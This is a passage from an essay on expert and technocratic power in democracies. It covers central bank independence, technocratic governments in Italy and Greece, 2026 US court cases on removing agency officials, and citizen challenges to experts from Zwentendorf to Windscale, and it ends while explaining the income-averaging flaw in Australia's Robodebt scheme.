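Unlike the Dutch planning bureau, which publishes estimates, central banks make decisions. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate that affects what people pay for mortgages and business loans. It is independent if elected politicians can't tell it what rate to set or dismiss its leaders for choosing one they dislike. Dozens of governments gave their central banks this protection in the 1990s.

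### Why governments tie their own hands

One reason to hand interest rates to independent experts is that governments facing re-election are tempted to cut them. Lower rates can raise employment within a year or so, while much of the inflation comes later. William Nordhaus's *The Political Business Cycle* (1975) set out this theory. There was a recent example: President Richard Nixon had pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, for easier money before the 1972 election. Inflation passed 12 per cent in 1974, though oil and food prices had also soared.

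Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a different argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which applies even to a government that only wants to help its citizens. Robert Barro and David Gordon later turned it into a model of inflation, which in a simple form looks like this:

L = π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

Here L is the government's loss, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. Unexpected inflation makes those wages cheaper for firms, which then hire more people, and b is how much the government values the extra jobs. If b is 4, the losses are:

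| | Government delivers 0% inflation | Government delivers 4% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 | −8 |
| People expect 4% | 16 | 8 |

The government does better by delivering 4 per cent inflation whatever people expect. Workers and firms can see this, so they expect 4 per cent and set wages accordingly. The country ends up with inflation and no extra jobs, although everyone would have preferred no inflation. Promising zero inflation doesn't help, because the government would gain by breaking its promise as soon as people believed it.

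In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments appoint a central banker who cares more about keeping inflation low than they do, so that inflation would settle at a lower rate. But Bennett McCallum pointed out in 1995 that a government able to appoint this banker can also change the law and remove them. The banker's independence therefore makes a promise of low inflation credible only if that independence is slow or embarrassing to undo. This creates a problem for democracy, because the harder it is for politicians to take the decision back, the closer the experts come to replacing them rather than acting on their behalf.

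Britain's elected government has usable power over its central bank, while euro area governments have mostly formal power over theirs. The British government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. In an extreme emergency, the Treasury can override the Bank with Parliament's approval. The European Central Bank (ECB) defines price stability for itself, and changing its mandate would require a new treaty ratified by every member state.

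Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, doubted that central bankers felt the temptation described in Barro and Gordon's model. He still favoured independence, because monetary policy needs patience and technical skill. In a 1997 essay he asked whether the same reasoning might apply to other areas of policy, such as taxes. If long time horizons and technical difficulty are enough to justify independence, it is hard to say which decisions should stay with elected politicians.

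### Does independence lower inflation?

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries over the years 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and averaged about 3 per cent inflation. New Zealand and Spain had the least independent ones and averaged about 8 per cent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, so countries did not seem to sacrifice growth or jobs for low inflation.

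Countries with independent central banks may have low inflation partly for other reasons. Adam Posen argued that where banks and other financial firms strongly oppose inflation, they help bring about both central bank independence and low inflation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might also have punished any government that let prices rise, even without an independent central bank.

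In a wider comparison, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors lost their jobs more often. This suggests practice matters more than law, although high inflation can also get a governor fired.

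Sudden changes provide better evidence. In May 1997 Britain's new Labour government surprised investors by giving the Bank of England control of interest rates. Within weeks, bond prices implied that investors expected lower inflation in the long run. British attitudes to inflation can't have changed that fast, so the reform probably caused the drop in expected inflation. This doesn't show that the reform lowered inflation itself.

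Thomas Drechsel studied the effect of political pressure by counting presidents' contacts with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Drechsel estimated that pressure like Nixon's raises prices persistently without a clear gain in output. His estimate relies heavily on one president, but it fits the British evidence. Central bank independence probably lowers inflation where governments respect it, but by less than the early comparisons suggested.

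### Tucker's conditions

Even if independence works, that doesn't make it legitimate. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy should give an agency this much protection. In his view, it should do so only if

- legislators can state a clear goal that outsiders can monitor
- the public's preferences about that goal are fairly stable
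- politicians would struggle to keep a promise to pursue it
- experts have tools that they can reasonably expect to work
- the agency won't have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

He also wanted legislators to define the agency's powers and procedures, make it explain itself in public, and decide beforehand who takes over in an emergency that the rules don't cover.

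Setting a short-term interest rate to meet an inflation target passes Tucker's test fairly easily. The difficulty is deciding which distributional effects count as "big", because every rate rise moves money from borrowers to savers. Tucker answers that these are mostly side effects that roughly even out over time, though that is less reassuring to someone who loses their house while rates are high.

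After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks took on tasks that fit his conditions less well. With short-term rates near zero, they created money to buy bonds, which lowers long-term rates. The Fed held less than $1 trillion of assets before the crisis and nearly $9 trillion in 2022. These purchases raise asset prices, and the Bank of England reported in 2012 that the richest 5 per cent of British households owned about 40 per cent of financial assets held outside pensions. A later study by the Bank's staff found little effect on overall inequality, because the policy also saved jobs. Buying government bonds might therefore still meet his conditions, but choosing which companies' debt to buy comes much closer to industrial policy.

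Bank supervision fails the first condition unless legislators define its goal more precisely. Anyone can check whether inflation was 2 per cent, but financial stability has no such simple measure, and years without a crisis may reflect either good supervision or luck. Tucker wanted legislators to say how severe a shock the banking system should be able to survive.

The ECB went furthest on 5 August 2011, when its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, and his successor, Mario Draghi, wrote privately to the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. They asked him to balance the budget by 2013, open local public services to competition, and change the rules on pensions, wage bargaining and dismissals. They suggested using emergency decrees, which parliament would ratify by the end of September. Three days later the ECB began buying Italian bonds. Italians learned of the request only when a newspaper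 published the letter. Pension rules are the kind of choice Tucker wanted to keep away from central bankers.

### Experts as prime ministers

Berlusconi resigned in November 2011, and an economist with no party took his place. Duncan McDonnell and Marco Valbruzzi (2014) define a technocrat in government as someone who has never held office for a party, isn't a party member, and has recognised expertise relevant to the job. They counted 24 governments led by technocrats in the European Union's 27 countries between the Second World War and mid-2013. Some of these governments just kept things running until an election, while others made major changes, and their cabinets ranged from all technocrats to mostly party politicians.

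| | Italy | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Mario Monti, economist and former European commissioner | Lucas Papademos, former vice-president of the ECB |
| Who chose him | President Giorgio Napolitano | Party leaders, after George Papandreou agreed to step down |
| Cabinet | No party politicians | Mostly party politicians |
| Confidence vote | 556 to 61 in the lower house | 255 to 38 |
| Outside lenders | No loan programme, but the ECB was buying Italy's bonds | Loans from euro-area governments and the IMF, with detailed conditions |
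| Next election | The new Five Star Movement won over 25 per cent and Monti's coalition about 10 per cent | The two main parties fell from 77 to 32 per cent between them |

Both men needed parliament's support and got it overwhelmingly, so neither seized power. But in Italy, members often had little to debate, because Monti's government made bills a matter of confidence about fifty times. Members then had to accept the text as it stood or bring down the government. Elected governments had done this too, though less often per month.

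Monti's pension reform passed this way within weeks of his taking office. It raised the retirement age, so many people who had already agreed to leave their jobs had to wait years for a pension, with no income in the meantime. The labour minister, Elsa Fornero, an economist who specialised in pensions, put their number at 65,000. In June 2012 a pension agency document put it at about 390,000. Longer debate might have revealed the problem sooner, because the people affected knew their own situation even if the ministry didn't. Parliament later passed several measures to help them.

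Parliament also kept a usable power to end the experiment. In December 2012 Berlusconi's party withdrew its support, and Monti resigned.

Greece already had less choice before Papademos took office. On 31 October 2011 the elected prime minister, Papandreou, announced a referendum on the terms of a second rescue loan. The leaders of Germany and France told him that the vote would really be about staying in the euro, and that Greece would get no more money until it was over. He dropped the referendum within days.

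In February 2012 the Greek parliament voted 199 to 74 to accept the conditions of a new loan, including a 22 per cent cut in the minimum wage. Without the loan, Greece couldn't pay a €14.5 billion debt due the next month. The lenders also wanted party leaders to promise in writing to keep to the program after the election. Members of parliament were free to vote no, but they thought the country would go bankrupt if they did.

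Creditors had more power here than experts did, although this looks like displacement by experts. Many of these creditors were elected governments, and two weeks later the German parliament debated the same loan and approved it by 496 votes to 90. Elected members deliberated over Greek wages in Berlin as well as Athens, and those in Berlin had the stronger position.

### Do people want experts in charge?

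Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani surveyed citizens of nine European democracies for *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (2022). They asked how far people agreed, for example, that their country's problems need experts to solve them, that parties do more harm than good, and that ordinary people don't know what is best for them. They then grouped respondents by their pattern of answers, so that someone who trusted scientists but also liked parties didn't count as a technocrat. Technocratic attitudes were widespread. Bertsou and Caramani could distinguish technocrats from populists, although both groups disliked ordinary politics.

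The Pew Research Center asks people whether it would be good or bad if experts, instead of elected officials, decided what was best for the country. Across 38 countries in 2017, a median of 49 per cent said it would be good, and a median of 78 per cent said the same of representative democracy. In a country with both of these figures, at least 27 per cent must have approved of both systems, even though Pew's wording makes them alternatives. In 2023 the median for rule by experts was 58 per cent across 24 countries.

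People who say they want experts to make decisions may simply be annoyed with politicians. In a 1998 American survey used in John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse's *Stealth Democracy*, 86 per cent agreed that officials should stop talking and take action, but only 31 per cent thought government would run better if it left decisions to unelected experts. Michael Neblo and colleagues later found that large majorities also agreed with opposing statements, such as that officials should debate things thoroughly before making major changes. They also found that many people who avoided ordinary politics were willing to take part in a serious discussion with their representative. These surveys show that people want competence and honesty, but not that most would give up their vote to get them.

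### Does expert rule feed populism?

After 2012, many writers argued that government by experts provokes a populist reaction. Moore explains that some political scientists see populism and technocracy as complements. Both promise to get things done without party bargaining, and the excesses of one seem to justify the other. Jeffrey Friedman even calls Donald Trump, not Monti, the ultimate technocrat, because Trump presents himself as a problem-solver whose solutions are obvious. Moore thinks this hides a real difference between populists and technocrats.

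Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer, writing in ProMarket, suggest why one majority might hand decisions to experts and a later one might attack those experts. Suppose policy A is worth 11 to each of 60 voters and nothing to the other 40, while policy B is worth 10 to all 100. The majority would choose A, worth 660 in total, but an expert who wanted to maximise welfare would choose B, worth 1,000. A majority that expects to lose power may hand the decision to experts as insurance, because experts will still give its interests some weight when it is a minority. A later majority that prefers A then has a reason to attack the experts. In their model, power can pass back and forth between majorities and experts indefinitely when majorities are only moderately secure and the same issue stays important.

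The model is useful because it doesn't require the experts to be corrupt or wrong. It also predicts that some countries will settle permanently on one system or the other, so it doesn't support the idea that power always moves to experts. But it is a theory, and Gratton and Edenhofer say only that they believe the United States is in such a cycle. They also assume that experts know what maximises welfare, which is often what people are arguing about.

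The election results in Italy and Greece don't prove much either. The Five Star Movement was founded in 2009, two years before Monti took office. In Greece, the left-wing Syriza and the far-right Golden Dawn together gained about 19 percentage points of the vote between the elections of 2009 and May 2012, but unemployment rose by about 14 points over roughly the same period. Yann Algan and colleagues (2017) compared European regions and found that each additional point of unemployment was associated with about one more point of the vote for populist parties. By that rough measure, the slump alone could account for most of the Greek swing.

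The causal evidence that economic hardship increases populist voting is stronger than the evidence that expert rule does. Populist parties also grew in countries such as Spain and France, which had party governments throughout. Expert rule may still have added to the populist vote, since voters who can't change economic policy by changing governments have reason to look beyond the usual parties. But nobody has cleanly separated this effect from that of austerity.

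### Taking power back from the experts

US President Donald Trump, who calls himself a champion of the people, has recently taken power from independent agencies. One of them, the Federal Trade Commission, enforces about 80 laws, mainly on competition and consumer protection. Congress gave it five members, no more than three from one party, and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democrats without alleging any of these. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

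In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that President Trump was entitled to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, and overruled a precedent from 1935. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that voters need to know whom to blame, and that they can know this if every official answers to the president. He also thought that protecting officials from the president often just makes them more subservient to Congress, rather than producing "a promised land of technocratic governance".

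Answering to Congress is hardly bad for democratic deliberation, since its members debate in public and come from both parties, while a president can decide alone. Roberts has a point about blame, because few voters could name an FTC commissioner. But voters choose a president once every four years, on hundreds of issues at once, and can't vote out one in his final term, so they have very little say over a particular merger.

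Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but saw a problem in the president now also controlling the powers Congress had given the agencies to make rules and judge cases. He wanted to return those powers to Congress and the courts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, doubted that Congress could ever rein in the president, since it would normally need enough votes to override his veto. Texas Standard lists other agencies where Trump has fired Democratic members, including those that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. When Sotomayor wrote, the FTC had only two members left and no Democrats to publish a dissent that outsiders could use against its decisions.

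The White House had also increased its control over the agencies' rules. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to OIRA, the office that already reviewed other regulators' cost-benefit analyses. He exempted the Fed's interest rate decisions but not its bank supervision.

The Fed has resisted presidential control better. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined. She denies the allegations and says he wants to force the Fed to lower interest rates. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as the FTC case, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Roberts warned that the alternative would let a president remove a governor "at any time, for any reason" (quoted in Fortune,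 2026).

Roberts argued that the Fed should be treated differently because it resembles the national banks of the early republic, which presidents didn't fully control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, asked how history could support both an absolute rule and an exception to it, according to Talking Points Memo. The exception is also narrow. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that it rests on monetary policy, which leaves the Fed's other powers in question. Sotomayor pointed out that these include the power to seek fines of up to $1 million a day.

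The Court also did not decide what counts as a good enough reason to fire a governor, Semafor reports, and said Trump could try again if he gave Cook notice and a chance to respond. In October 2026 he set up a committee of three of his own officials to consider her case. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) says the committee will meet in private on 14 December. Cook has refused to attend, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

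Trump has had more success through appointments, which need the Senate's approval. The Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh, his choice for chairman, in May 2026. The previous chairman, Jerome Powell, could have retired but stayed on as a governor. He said he was protecting the Fed from the administration's legal attacks, according to WTOP News' *Unorthodox leadership change at the Fed* (2026). Staying also denied Trump a vacancy. Powell may have had good reasons, but he was an unelected official using his own job to limit an elected president's influence.

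In November the Democrats won the Senate, which lets them block any new nominee. Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump's reach at the Fed* reports that Trump is one seat short of a majority on the board. Voters therefore gained some influence over the Fed through the Senate's old power over appointments, not the president's new power to dismiss people.

Anyone who thinks the Fed has the wrong priorities can ask Congress to change the Fed's instructions. Congress did this in 1977, when it told the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and it could debate those goals again without removing Fed officials.

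## When have citizens won decisions back from experts?

Citizens who object to an expert decision can rarely rewrite the experts' instructions, as Congress can, so they first have to get a hearing. Campaigners in Austria and the United States got one in the 1970s and 1980s, and each time they changed the outcome at least a little. Objectors to a British nuclear plant got a much more thorough hearing but changed almost nothing.

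### Austria votes on a finished power station

Austria's government approved a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1969. According to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, a small circle of party leaders, scientists, unions, employers and electricity companies made the decision. The electricity companies were the least keen, because Austria still had cheap hydroelectric power to develop. In the early 1970s, over half of the region's residents supported the plant, and most of the rest didn't mind either way. When an opponent, Walter Soyka, came to the planning hearing in 1972 with authority to speak for more than 900 people, the state police removed him.

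Opposition grew, and in 1976 the government responded by funding a series of public debates where experts would explain nuclear power. It assumed that people objected because they knew too little. But opponents filled the halls, and they got the publicity they needed when the national press reported ordinary citizens, including young women, challenging eminent scientists.

Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted the opposition People's Party to share responsibility for switching the plant on. In the summer of 1978 its leader, Josef Taus, refused. He said his party still supported nuclear power in principle but wanted the safety questions settled first. Kreisky had enough votes in parliament to go ahead alone, but then he would have taken all the blame. He called a referendum instead. Unlike voters in some American cities, Austrian voters could not have demanded one by petition.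 Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* explains that a majority in parliament decides whether to put an ordinary law to the people.

In the 5 November 1978 vote on starting the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant, 1,606,308 people voted against and 1,576,839 voted for, according to the plant's *The Year 1978*. Polls had predicted a clear win for supporters. The plant would have opened if about 15,000 people had switched sides.

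Kreisky had hinted before the vote that he might resign if he lost, and many Austrians still believe this decided the result by giving his opponents a reason to vote no. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE disagrees, citing a 1980 poll in which 52.5 per cent were still against the plant. Bayer puts more weight on the People's Party, which told its supporters to follow their consciences. Many of them favoured nuclear power but stayed at home, and turnout was low where the party was strongest. The margin was so narrow that either of these explanations, or several others, could be right.

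In December parliament unanimously banned nuclear power. The protest movement then faded, and Bayer reports that opinion moved in favour of the plant during the early 1980s. Both big parties had said that only another referendum could reverse the first. In March 1985 the Social Democrats proposed one and won the vote in parliament by 91 to 90, short of the two-thirds they needed. Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *After the Referendum* recounts that the owners began winding up the company that month, after spending a total of 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion). The Chernobyl disaster a year later ended the debate over the plant.

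Zwentendorf is a good counterexample to the strong inevitability thesis. Austria had a finished plant and trained staff, and it has managed without nuclear power ever since, although it imports some electricity from countries that use it. The case is also some evidence against the weak thesis, that decisions drift to experts unless people resist. People resisted in 1978, but the movement had gone by 1985. By then the ban was law, and it stayed in place without anyone having to fight for it because the parties couldn't agree to open the plant.

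### Cambridge asks its residents about gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. Leading researchers agreed to suspend the work in 1974, and met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss how to do it safely. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, published safety guidelines. Scientists had spotted the danger and largely decided for themselves what to do about it.

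Harvard was planning a laboratory for experiments that needed P3 containment, the second strictest of the guidelines' four levels. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the laboratory the day the guidelines came out. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long feuded with the university, told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople (recorded in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). Two weeks later, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" halt to the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the halt.

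The council also wanted a board to study the question. In a memo for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute had started among scientists and he doubted he could find any who hadn't made up their minds. He picked residents instead, including a nun from a local hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse, a doctor and a businessman who had once been mayor.

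The board could hire consultants and ask for the laboratory plans. It met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. In December it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions, and in February 1977 the council made this law. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city went further than the NIH by, among other things, requiring the universities' safety committees to include someone to represent laboratory technicians and requiring specific safety training for people doing the work.

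The citizens spent months reaching largely the same answer that most biologists had already given, but the city gained authority over the research. The universities had been following guidelines from the body that funded them, and from 1977 they had to obey a local law. The technicians, who would have been the first to fall ill, also had a representative. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work.

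The board's success also depended on Sullivan asking it a narrow question, whether the experiments might harm public health in Cambridge. Some critics cared more about whether scientists should redesign living things at all, and who should profit if they did, but he did not ask the board about either. Its seven residents could agree about ventilation and training more easily than about those questions.

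The arrangement lasted. A permanent citizens' committee was already at work by December 1977, when members of the old board came to advise it (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). A later version of the law, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), still required everyone in the city who used the technique to follow the NIH guidelines.

### Patients who learned to design trials

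American AIDS activists had no council to appeal to. In the mid-1980s the disease killed nearly everyone who developed it, and joining a clinical trial was often the only legal way to get an experimental drug. Federal researchers decided who could join. They typically gave the drug to half the patients and a placebo to the other half, without telling anyone who got which. They often turned away people who were taking other medicines, so that only the drug could explain a difference between the groups.

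Dying people had good reasons to break these rules. Some had their pills analysed to find out if they were placebos. Others shared pills with fellow patients, so that everyone got some of the drug, or took other medicines in secret.

Patients on the placebo could ruin a trial by secretly taking the drug. Suppose 40 in every 100 patients die without the drug and 20 in every 100 die with it. If 30 of the 100 patients on the placebo take the drug, about 34 of the 100 will die instead of 40. The drug will then appear to save 14 lives instead of 20, and in a small trial researchers might conclude that it doesn't work.

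*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how activists, many of them from the protest group ACT UP, used facts like these to gain credibility. They taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers in the researchers' own terms. They presented themselves as the voice of people with AIDS, without whom there could be no trials. They also combined moral and scientific arguments, claiming that strict trials were cruel to patients and that they gave unreliable results because desperate patients cheat.

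The activists also had allies among the experts. Statisticians had argued for years about whether a trial should study very similar patients under tight control or a wide range of patients under something like ordinary medical conditions. The activists backed the second approach, which some respected statisticians already preferred, so a researcher who disagreed could no longer dismiss it as a layman's mistake.

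Researchers began to accept a wider range of patients into AIDS trials and to let them take other medicines. Activists joined the committees that planned federal trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let patients have some drugs before testing was complete. The FDA's changes are harder to credit to activists than the new trial designs are, because drug companies and conservatives who disliked regulation also wanted faster approval.

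Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial of it, so earlier access may mean it takes longer to find out whether the drug works. By 1994 activists were divided over early access, and some asked the FDA not to rush the approval of a new drug, saquinavir, before a larger trial. Epstein also points out that activists who mastered the science became experts of a kind, which set them apart from other patients. The best-known activists were mostly educated white men, while many people with AIDS were not. Dewey's warning about experts losing touch with the public can apply to self-taught experts too.

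### A hundred days at Windscale

In the 1970s British Nuclear Fuels, a state-owned company, wanted to build a plant called THORP at Windscale, in north-west England, to extract uranium and plutonium from used British and foreign reactor fuel. In March 1977 the environment secretary, Peter Shore, took over the decision from the county council and ordered a public inquiry. It heard evidence from 14 June to 4 November, according to Greenhalgh, who had previously run the British Nuclear Forum, an industry group. Sir Roger Parker, a judge, presided, advised by a radiobiologist and a chemical engineer.

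The objectors could cross-examine the other side's experts about the case for the plant, a right the Midlands motorway objectors had been refused. Weber had thought this kind of questioning would keep officials honest. Parker listened for a hundred days, then recommended building the plant without delay, and the House of Commons approved it in 1978.

Wynne argues in *Rationality and Ritual* that the inquiry treated a dispute about values as one about facts. He had taken part on the objectors' side, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his argument doesn't depend on whether THORP was a good idea. Many objectors feared that a country that built the plant would come to depend on plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and would have to trust a secretive industry to look after the plutonium for generations. Parker divided this worry into separate questions that evidence could answer, such as how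 much radiation the plant would release, and answered them one at a time.

On the spread of nuclear weapons, Parker thought that if Britain refused to reprocess other countries' fuel, they might build their own plants and end up with more plutonium. That prediction was sensible and may have been correct, but it doesn't address the objection that Britain shouldn't trade in plutonium whatever other countries do. Similarly, a judge can find that a company's estimate of its discharges is accurate without settling whether people should trust the company for the next fifty years.

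Wynne calls the inquiry a ritual because, in his view, the authorities had fixed its rules and scope in advance, and it then made their decision look like the product of impartial reason. This explains why people could speak for days and still feel that nobody had answered them. But the claim is hard to test, since the losers of any inquiry can say that it addressed the wrong question.

Parker could reasonably have replied that a judge shouldn't decide what a country values, and that elected members of Parliament could do so when they voted. They could have rejected the plant, so this wasn't displacement. But the report they had when they voted presented most of the objections as factual mistakes. THORP opened in 1994 and closed in 2018.

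### Congress hires its own experts, then lets them go

Few groups can afford a hundred-day inquiry, and most new technologies never get one. Congress tried a more permanent solution in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to warn members early about the effects new technologies might have. Members of Parliament who had to judge Britain's traffic forecasts could have benefited from a similar office.

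Congressional committees requested studies from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and a board of senators and representatives, with equal numbers from each party, decided which to approve. OTA's staff then consulted outside experts and affected groups, and released each report to Congress and the public at the same time. Under John Gibbons, its director for most of the 1980s, the office avoided recommending policies and set out options instead. It produced about 750 publications in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

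There is little evidence that these reports changed decisions. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, which is sympathetic to the office, concedes that its reports only occasionally had a clear effect. One may be OTA's 1983 report on lie detectors, which found that research had not shown them to be reliable for screening employees. Congress banned most private employers from using them that way in 1988, but unions and civil liberties groups had also been campaigning for the ban.

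Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut its staff. It would have been hard for them to ask other agencies to shrink without making cuts of their own, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a convenient choice. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) put the saving at $22 million a year and the loss at 200 jobs. Critics said the office duplicated work available elsewhere. It closed at the end of September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so a future Congress could revive it by funding it.

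The Congressional Budget Office, founded two years after OTA, survived the same cuts. Congress had built the office's estimates into its budget procedures, so members needed them to pass laws, but those procedures didn't require anyone to read OTA's reports.

### Danish citizens question the specialists

OTA consulted interested groups, but its staff wrote the reports. Denmark's Board of Technology, founded in 1986, gave part of that job to ordinary citizens. *Consensus Conferences*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the board began preparing several months before parliament had to deal with an issue. A conference worked roughly like this:

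1. The board chose a panel of about fifteen volunteers who varied in age, education and occupation and had no special knowledge of the subject.
2. The panel spent two weekends learning about it, then decided which questions to ask and helped choose the experts.
3. At a public meeting lasting several days, the experts answered and the panel questioned them further.
4. The panel wrote a report that all its members could accept. Experts could correct factual errors but not the conclusions.
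5. The board sent the report to parliament and the press.

The second step, in which citizens set the questions, deals with Wynne's complaint about Windscale. A panel could ask whether a technology was worth having, as well as whether it was safe. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) examines a 2003 conference on environmental economics, where a panel questioned specialists about putting a money value on nature. In the United States, agencies had mostly left that question to economists.

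Danish politicians sometimes acted in line with a panel's report. After a 1987 conference on gene technology, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme, though members may have had doubts about that work anyway. In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament and concluded that the conferences could assist parliament's decisions but not replace them. His evidence is politicians' accounts of their own behaviour, and few politicians would admit to ignoring the public.

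Parliament ended the board's public funding when it adopted the budget for 2012. EPTA (2011), a network of European technology assessment bodies, told members of parliament in an open letter that Denmark was regarded as a leader in the field, but parliament still abolished the board. A non-profit foundation took over the board's name and methods in 2012, but it had no annual grant and expected to work more for clients other than parliament.

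OTA and the Danish board had good reputations and small budgets, but politicians of different parties closed them to save a little money. Both could only advise, so legislators could do without them in the short term. The Dutch planning bureau is safer because parties want its figures before every election.

### What did the successful campaigns share?

People often explain these successes by four conditions: somebody outside the expert body could block the decision, experts disagreed in public, the opponents were organised, and the opponents had time to learn the subject.

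| | Who could block it | Did experts disagree? | Organised opponents | Time to make the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf | Parliament, then voters | Yes | A national movement | At least two years | The plant never opened |
| Cambridge | The city council | Yes | Residents and some scientists | About seven months | Research continued under city rules |
| AIDS trials | Patients, by not taking part | Yes | ACT UP and others | Several years | Researchers changed how they ran trials |
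| Windscale | The minister and Parliament | Yes | Local and national groups | A hundred days of hearings | The plant went ahead |

Windscale had all four, so they don't guarantee success. The clearest difference is whether the people who could block the decision had a reason to. Taus saw a chance to embarrass the chancellor, Cambridge's council enjoyed standing up to Harvard, and AIDS patients wanted drugs. In Britain, both main parties supported THORP. In Cambridge and in the AIDS trials, it probably also helped that opponents could get much of what they wanted without stopping the work altogether.

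The evidence for the four conditions is uneven. Outsiders can alter a decision only if somebody has the power to block or change it. This is close to a matter of logic, although the AIDS case shows that the power need not come from the law. Courts and parliaments later gave people caught up in automated welfare systems a more formal version of it. There is some direct evidence for the role of disagreement among experts. Sullivan wrote that it was why he did not appoint scientists, and Epstein traces how activists used it. The evidence for organisation is more mixed. Bayer credits Austria's movement with forcing the plant onto the political agenda, but thinks that rivalry between the parties decided the result.

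The claim that opponents need time rests only on comparisons between cases. The causation could run the other way, since a strong movement can win delays that a weak one can't.

Four cases are also too few to support much of a conclusion, and three of them are well known because the campaigners won something. Few people write about petitions that agencies ignored. Comparative studies of protest movements, summarised by Bayer, have found that the same factors combine differently from one case to the next. If 15,000 Austrians had voted the other way, Zwentendorf would count as a failure like Windscale, although only the last entry in its row would be different.

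## What have automated systems and AI been allowed to decide in government?

People who depend on a benefit can't avoid the office that pays it, unlike AIDS patients, who could put pressure on researchers by staying out of a trial. In the 2010s the Australian and Dutch governments used software to help find people who had supposedly claimed too much, and each wrongly pursued tens of thousands of people or more. The software was much simpler than today's AI. In each country it took years to stop the practice.

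### A year's pay divided by 26

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the yearly income figures that employers sent to the tax office. According to the overview of an official inquiry, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), officials used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details.

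In 2015 the department began replacing these checks with a largely automated process, later known as Robodebt. It took the income an employer reported, spread it evenly over the period the employer gave, and compared the result with what the person declared. If the person didn't explain the difference, the department treated the average as their real income and demanded money back.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. While unemployed, she claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight and correctly reports no income. The benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

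| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | A$550 | A$10 |
| Overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$540 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$7,020 |

The scheme also charged a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring her debt to A$7,722. Averaging understates her income for the months she worked, but that doesn't help her because she claimed nothing then. Exact job dates from her employer would prevent the error, but employers only had to give the financial year.

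This was common, since many people claim benefits because their work is irregular. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert witness at the inquiry, notes that averaging is especially unreliable for students because the Australian tax and academic years don't coincide.

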